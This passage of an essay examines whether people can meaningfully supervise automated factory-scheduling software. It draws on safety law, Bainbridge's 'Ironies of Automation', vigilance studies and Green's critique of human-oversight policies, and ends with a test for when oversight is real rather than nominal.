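US safety rules have much the same effect, though they work differently. OSHA's lockout rule protects workers during servicing, regardless of who or what sends the start command, and mostly leaves normal production to the rules on machine guards. Employers also have a general duty to remove recognised serious hazards, which could include a scheduler that keeps starting jobs while workers clear jams. California bars large warehouse employers from setting quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety laws. That law covers warehouses, but it is a useful model for factories.

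China's Work Safety Law gives employees the right to refuse instructions that break safety rules and to stop work when they face immediate danger. China also has national standards on lockout and unexpected machine start-up. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are more relevant to scheduling because they require companies that provide work-scheduling services to protect workers' pay and rest. But the rules were written for online platforms, such as those that send orders to couriers, and they don't require a person to make scheduling decisions.

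The EU and the United States also protect workers who refuse dangerous work, within limits. The US Supreme Court upheld the US protection in 1980, in a case about two Whirlpool employees who refused to walk on a mesh screen above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen and died less than two weeks earlier.

So none of these laws generally requires a person to release each production job. An employer may let software do it if the machine is safe to start, the software is fit for its purpose, and, where the AI Act's oversight rules apply, someone can understand the system and stop it. Some jobs will still need a person to release them because of a customer's contract, an industry's quality rules or the plant's own risk assessment. Workers have the legal right to refuse whether a person or software released the job, but an operator can use that right only if the machine allows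 enough time to reach the hold button.

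## Whether people can supervise a scheduler they no longer operate

In an invented example, a plant has 200 networked machines that each take three jobs an hour. The scheduler releases 600 jobs an hour, so one person approving them all would have six seconds for each. That is long enough to read a job number and a due date, but not to find out whether a mechanic replaced the pump on booth 2 this morning.

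An alarm could pick out suspicious releases for the reviewer to check. Suppose that 0.5% of releases are bad, which is three an hour, and that the alarm catches 80% of them but also goes off for 5% of the good ones. The reviewer gets about 32 alarms an hour, of which 2.4, or 7%, concern a real fault. That leaves nearly two minutes for each alarm, but the reviewer will soon learn that most alarms are false. About five bad releases in an eight-hour shift also set off no alarm, so nobody checks them.

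A more sensitive alarm would barely help, because even if it caught every bad release, real faults would still make up only 9% of the alarms. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of good releases would raise that share to 29%.

Reviewers in this position can fail in several ways. Someone who approves every job out of habit is right 99.5% of the time, so they rarely have a reason to stop. Others look at the job but trust the software so much that they take its choice as evidence that nothing is wrong. Those who spot a problem may need a long time to work out what is happening, because they haven't been following the state of the plant. Planners may also lose the ability to make schedules after a few years of only approving them.

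### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how these problems arise in process plants, where software controls the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

She argues that a designer who considers operators slow and unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. They also have to cope with the designer's mistakes. Their main duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

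Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The process is also probably already misbehaving when the operator takes over, so taking over requires more skill than usual.

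The operator must also understand the plant well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. People build this understanding by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

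Even highly motivated people can't monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody then has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring an automated system "has been given an impossible task". A company installs scheduling software because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do. People therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if their judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to evaluate them either.

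That conclusion is too strong for some of the checks an operator makes. Nobody can confirm in six seconds that a schedule for 200 machines has the shortest possible makespan. But an operator can look into the powder hopper and, without any calculation, compare the schedule with a fact that the scheduling data may not contain. Supervision is more likely to work when people check something the software hasn't than when they try to repeat its work.

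Factories also have an advantage over aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and costs little, and holding a job in a queue usually meets both conditions. The recommendation is harder to apply to an oven full of half-cured brackets.

A scheduler can hide a developing fault by moving work away from a machine that is slowing down. Deliveries stay on time while the plant's spare capacity shrinks, and managers may not notice until a second machine fails and many orders are late. Bainbridge warns that automatic control may similarly compensate for a problem until it is too late to correct.

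### What experiments on monitoring found

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, published in 1950. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported an experiment in which people searched for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Bad releases in the 200-machine plant are even rarer, at one in 200, although they are more common among those the alarm flags. If the reviewer missed only 15% of the real faults that the alarm flagged, the alarm and reviewer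 together would stop 68% of bad releases, or about two of the three that occur each hour.

Trust in a reliable machine adds to the problem. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The participants noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People did much better in a second experiment where watching the gauges was their only task. A production supervisor usually has other work, and a good scheduler is reliable nearly all the time, so factory conditions resemble the ones in which people did worst.

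Supervision can make the overall result worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid reduced performance. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer gave them extra work. Planners who draw up a schedule of their own to check the software's may have the same problem.

None of these experiments involved production scheduling, so they are better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it would fail in a factory, where experienced planners might do better than laboratory volunteers.

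### Whether a required reviewer can do harm

Requiring people to check an algorithm's decisions may do harm if they can't do the checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people can't provide the oversight the policies demand. He argues that the requirement makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. Green would make the institution responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works.

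Green's practical objection is that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as with the six-second approvals described earlier. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his comments to the Financial Times about systems such as Gmail's spam protection.

Salgado-Criado cites Green's work and accepts that human oversight has had limited success in some applications. He proposes relying on an overseer outside the decision process, because he considers it a fundamental design flaw to put a person inside it only so that someone is responsible for the outcome. This is close to Green's own remedy and leaves a similar difficulty, since a manager who glances at the weekly figures can also supervise poorly.

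Another reply is that people want human decision-makers for reasons besides accuracy. Salgado-Criado draws on democratic theory to distinguish accepting a decision because the right person made it from accepting it because it turned out well. Green's evidence weakens only the second reason for requiring a reviewer. The first reason seems weak when the job is a batch of brackets, but an employee may reasonably want a person to decide whether a dangerous job starts.

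Green's argument also concerns governments, which may lose little when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit. A factory pays for its own scrap, so it has a reason to check whether its reviewers catch errors. It has less reason to check whether they prevent harm to workers, especially illness that appears years later.

Factories can meet Green's demand for evidence fairly easily. Suppose a plant adds 50 deliberately wrong jobs to the approval list over several months and blocks them from running. If the reviewer catches 40, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially increases its failures, so the plant should announce the tests in advance and identify each planted job immediately afterwards. A company subject to Article 14 of the AI Act could use the result to choose and train its overseers.

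### Fewer approvals and a gradual handover

One remedy is to require approval only for jobs with serious consequences. If 5% of the 600 hourly releases qualify, the reviewer has 30 an hour and two minutes for each. But faults remain just as rare among these jobs. If 0.5% are bad, the reviewer sees a bad one only about once every six hours and 40 minutes. Approval is therefore more likely to work if it includes an action such as inspecting the machine, because reading a screen encourages the same habit as before. The executives in Salgado-Criado's study preferred this arrangement, but he didn't measure how many errors it prevents.

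Companies can also hand over control gradually, as Seagate did in its staged trials. Operators can compare the software's choices with their own while they still make schedules themselves, and managers can stop the handover before a mistake spreads through the whole plant. Seagate's experience shows that this is practical, though it had no similar plant that switched all at once to compare against.

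Bainbridge's point about inherited skill reveals a weakness in such trials. The people supervising the scheduler have usually spent years scheduling by hand, so they may supervise it better than anyone who later replaces them. A plant that measures their performance should repeat the test when people without that experience take over.

### Explanations and decision logs

Planners say they want explanations. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, gave a 31-question survey to all 11 production planners on a team responsible for a multinational manufacturer's German sites. Every day, the planners manually adjusted the schedules produced by their existing software, which the company planned to replace.

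The survey asked about two tasks. In the first, a delivery fails to arrive and the planner has to repair a schedule that was already set. Six planners said they wouldn't trust the software's new schedule without additional information. Eight said the same about the second task, the daily planning of future jobs. None would trust the software to repair schedules just because its past repairs had been good.

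However, nine of the 11 wanted information about the software's search for a schedule to be short enough to fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something on a screen. Seven wanted to see the three best schedules when there were several valid ones. Heider and colleagues add that checking an explanation must take much less time than doing the planning by hand.

The survey records what planners want, which may differ from what helps them catch a bad schedule. An explanation that makes planners more comfortable could even lead them to check less. In explanations of a finished schedule, eight planners wanted to know why the software had broken a constraint, but only four wanted to see the developers' assumptions about the problem. In the case of printer C, the useful information would have been the assumption that all three printers could make the 3-hour parts.

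Bainbridge would go further than adding explanations. She argues that if a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a speed the person can keep up with, even if other methods are more efficient. Genetti, Scarton and colleagues tried something similar with Adige, an Italian maker of laser-cutting and tube-bending machines, in *An intelligent Digital Twin based on machine learning for interpretable decision-making* (2025). Their software learns a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a scheduling choice, and a language model explains the tree in ordinary words. Planners can also state preferences that influence the tree. Genetti and colleagues report that the resulting policies are readable and effective. Planners should still be able to see the tree itself, in case the language model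 describes it wrongly.

An engineer could look up the relevant entries in a decision log after a late order. Nobody would read the whole log, because in the 200-machine plant it would gain 600 entries an hour. The dispatcher in *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, keeps such a log, but the thesis didn't test it with operators.

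The thesis also suggests tracking the chance that jobs finish early, which one person could realistically watch. This chance fell from 100% to 40% as the simulated job times became more variable. The thesis proposes recalculating the schedule with more slack when it drops below 50%. Watching this figure is the kind of overall judgement that Bainbridge considers possible, but the figure covers only timing, so it would not change if a booth sprayed the wrong blue on schedule.

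### Practice, a fallback and permission to stop

Bainbridge suggests preserving operators' skill by giving them manual control for a short period in every shift. One person couldn't schedule all 200 machines by hand, but could manage a group of ten, which take 30 jobs an hour. If manual scheduling reduced that group's output by 10%, the plant would lose three of the 4,800 jobs it completes in a shift for an hour's practice. If all 20 groups did this, it would lose a noticeable 60 jobs, or 1.25%. Bainbridge bases the suggestion on how people learn and offers no trial showing that an hour is enough.

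Where manual control is impractical, operators can practise on a simulator, and a plant with a digital twin already has much of what this requires. A simulator can only present faults that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the field of human factors, which tends to treat differences in how people work as something to eliminate. It argues that procedures, training and automation would rarely work without people's ability to adapt. Factory operators who only click "accept" have little room to do so.

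A fallback schedule gives people time to recover their awareness of the plant. If that takes half an hour, as it could for Bainbridge's manual operators, the scheduler would normally release 300 jobs in the meantime. A simple fallback is to keep two checked jobs waiting at every machine. Each job takes 20 minutes, so staff can freeze all new allocations and the plant can keep running for at least 40 minutes. This works only if the waiting jobs are sound and the people on duty have rehearsed what to do next. The plant should also test the fallback during normal production before relying on it in a breakdown.

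People must also feel free to stop the software. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators may have been stubborn, but she also points out that operators who keep their skills know they can take over if they need to. One anecdote isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and managers won't find out if they punish every unnecessary stop.

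Suppose, again using invented figures, that an unnecessary hold costs €20 and a justified one prevents a €5,000 loss. Holding a suspicious job then saves money on average if the suspicion is right more than once in 250 times. But an operator whose bonus depends on output has a reason to let the job run, and so does one who must explain every mistaken hold to a supervisor. The plant should therefore exclude the time lost to holds from individual performance figures. Managers can still look into an operator who holds far more jobs than everyone else.

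### Where to place a limited number of reviews

If people have time for only a few reviews, the timing matters. Luo and Ding (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. In their model, an AI agent produces a piece of work, such as a report, in T stages, and a person reviews it K times. The person knows what the work should be like, but the agent knows this only in part. At each review, the agent corrects everything it has produced so far.

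In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error in a new stage is σ² times the number of stages since the last review. A review leaves a share κ of that error, so κ = 0.2 means it removes 80%. Reviewing carries a penalty of λ for each stage of accumulated work. The ratio η = λ/σ² compares this penalty with the rate at which errors grow.

Let d(0) be the number of stages up to the first review, d(1) the number between the first and second, and so on, with d(K) the number after the last review. The best plan minimises

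the sum over j from 0 to K − 1 of [κ·d(j)·(d(j) + 1)/2 + η·(K − j)·d(j)], plus d(K)·(d(K) + 1)/2.

The first term is the error that remains in reviewed work, the second is the effort of reviewing, and the last is the error in unreviewed work. The factor K − j appears because the reviewer has to reread early work at every later review.

With ten stages, three reviews and κ = 0.5, the best plan puts the reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 when reviewing takes little effort (η = 0.1). At η = 0.8, they come after stages 1, 3 and 7. If η is above 6, reading a long draft takes so much effort that they come after stages 1, 2 and 3. Luo and Ding prove that, when later reviews take more effort, the gaps between reviews in the best plan never get shorter.

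The study tested six plans on ten-stage tasks, which involved writing the related-work sections of 40 research papers and building ten web pages. Language models did the work, took the part of the human reviewer and scored the results out of 10.

| Reviews after stages | Average score, writing | Average score, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
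| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Three reviews were better than none, whatever their timing. For writing, the timing made almost no difference to quality, since the five scores are within 0.2 of each other and each has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18. For web pages, all-early and all-late reviews did worse, but the gap between the best plan and evenly spaced reviews is smaller than the standard error of either. The main benefit of reviewing early is therefore that there is less to read. The simulated reviewers couldn't get bored, so the experiment leaves out the main difficulty in supervising a scheduler.

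The model suits some factory tasks better than others. A planner who reviews a weekly schedule while the software builds it day by day is in roughly the situation Luo and Ding describe, because later reviews cover more days and the software can still correct the earlier days.

In a stream of released jobs, however, checking the 400th job of the day takes no longer than checking the first, so the reason for reviewing early doesn't apply. A later review also can't correct a bracket that is already painted. The model assumes that errors grow at the same rate after every review, but in a factory the risk may jump when a mechanic replaces a pump or a new product arrives. It also gives every review the same κ, although a person's tenth check of the day may be less careful than the first. A plant could sensibly space its routine checks evenly and add one after every repair or change of product.

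### A test of real oversight

A person has real oversight of a job only if they have the information to recognise a problem, enough time to act, the competence to judge what to do, and the power to change the outcome. The change must also still be reversible. If any one of these conditions fails, the oversight is nominal. Even if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

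In one invented case, the scheduler has allocated some blue brackets to booth 2, where a mechanic replaced the pump this morning, and work on them is due to start in 20 minutes. In another, a machining centre is already cutting the first of 12 steel housings when the operator hears the tool start to chatter.

| Condition | Brackets awaiting release | Housing being machined |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The operator saw the mechanic at work | The operator hears the chatter |
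| Time | 20 minutes | Perhaps ten seconds |
| Competence | Knowing that a new pump needs a test | Judging by ear whether the tool will mark the part |
| Power | A hold button | A stop button |
| Reversibility | Complete, since the booth hasn't sprayed anything | None for metal already cut, but 11 parts are untouched |

The operator has real oversight of the brackets. A planner in the office probably doesn't if the screen shows only the queue and the due date, even with full authority to cancel the job. Lenovo's planners, who review whole schedules, could have the same problem. If the operator needs the planner's permission to hold the brackets, neither has real oversight alone, and the outcome depends on whether the planner answers the phone within 20 minutes.

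Stopping the machine may save the tool, but it can't restore the metal already cut from the first housing. The operator can still protect the other 11 if the stop button holds the whole batch. If it stops only the machine, and the fault is in the cutting program, the scheduler may send the remaining housings to a neighboring machine to be cut with the same program.
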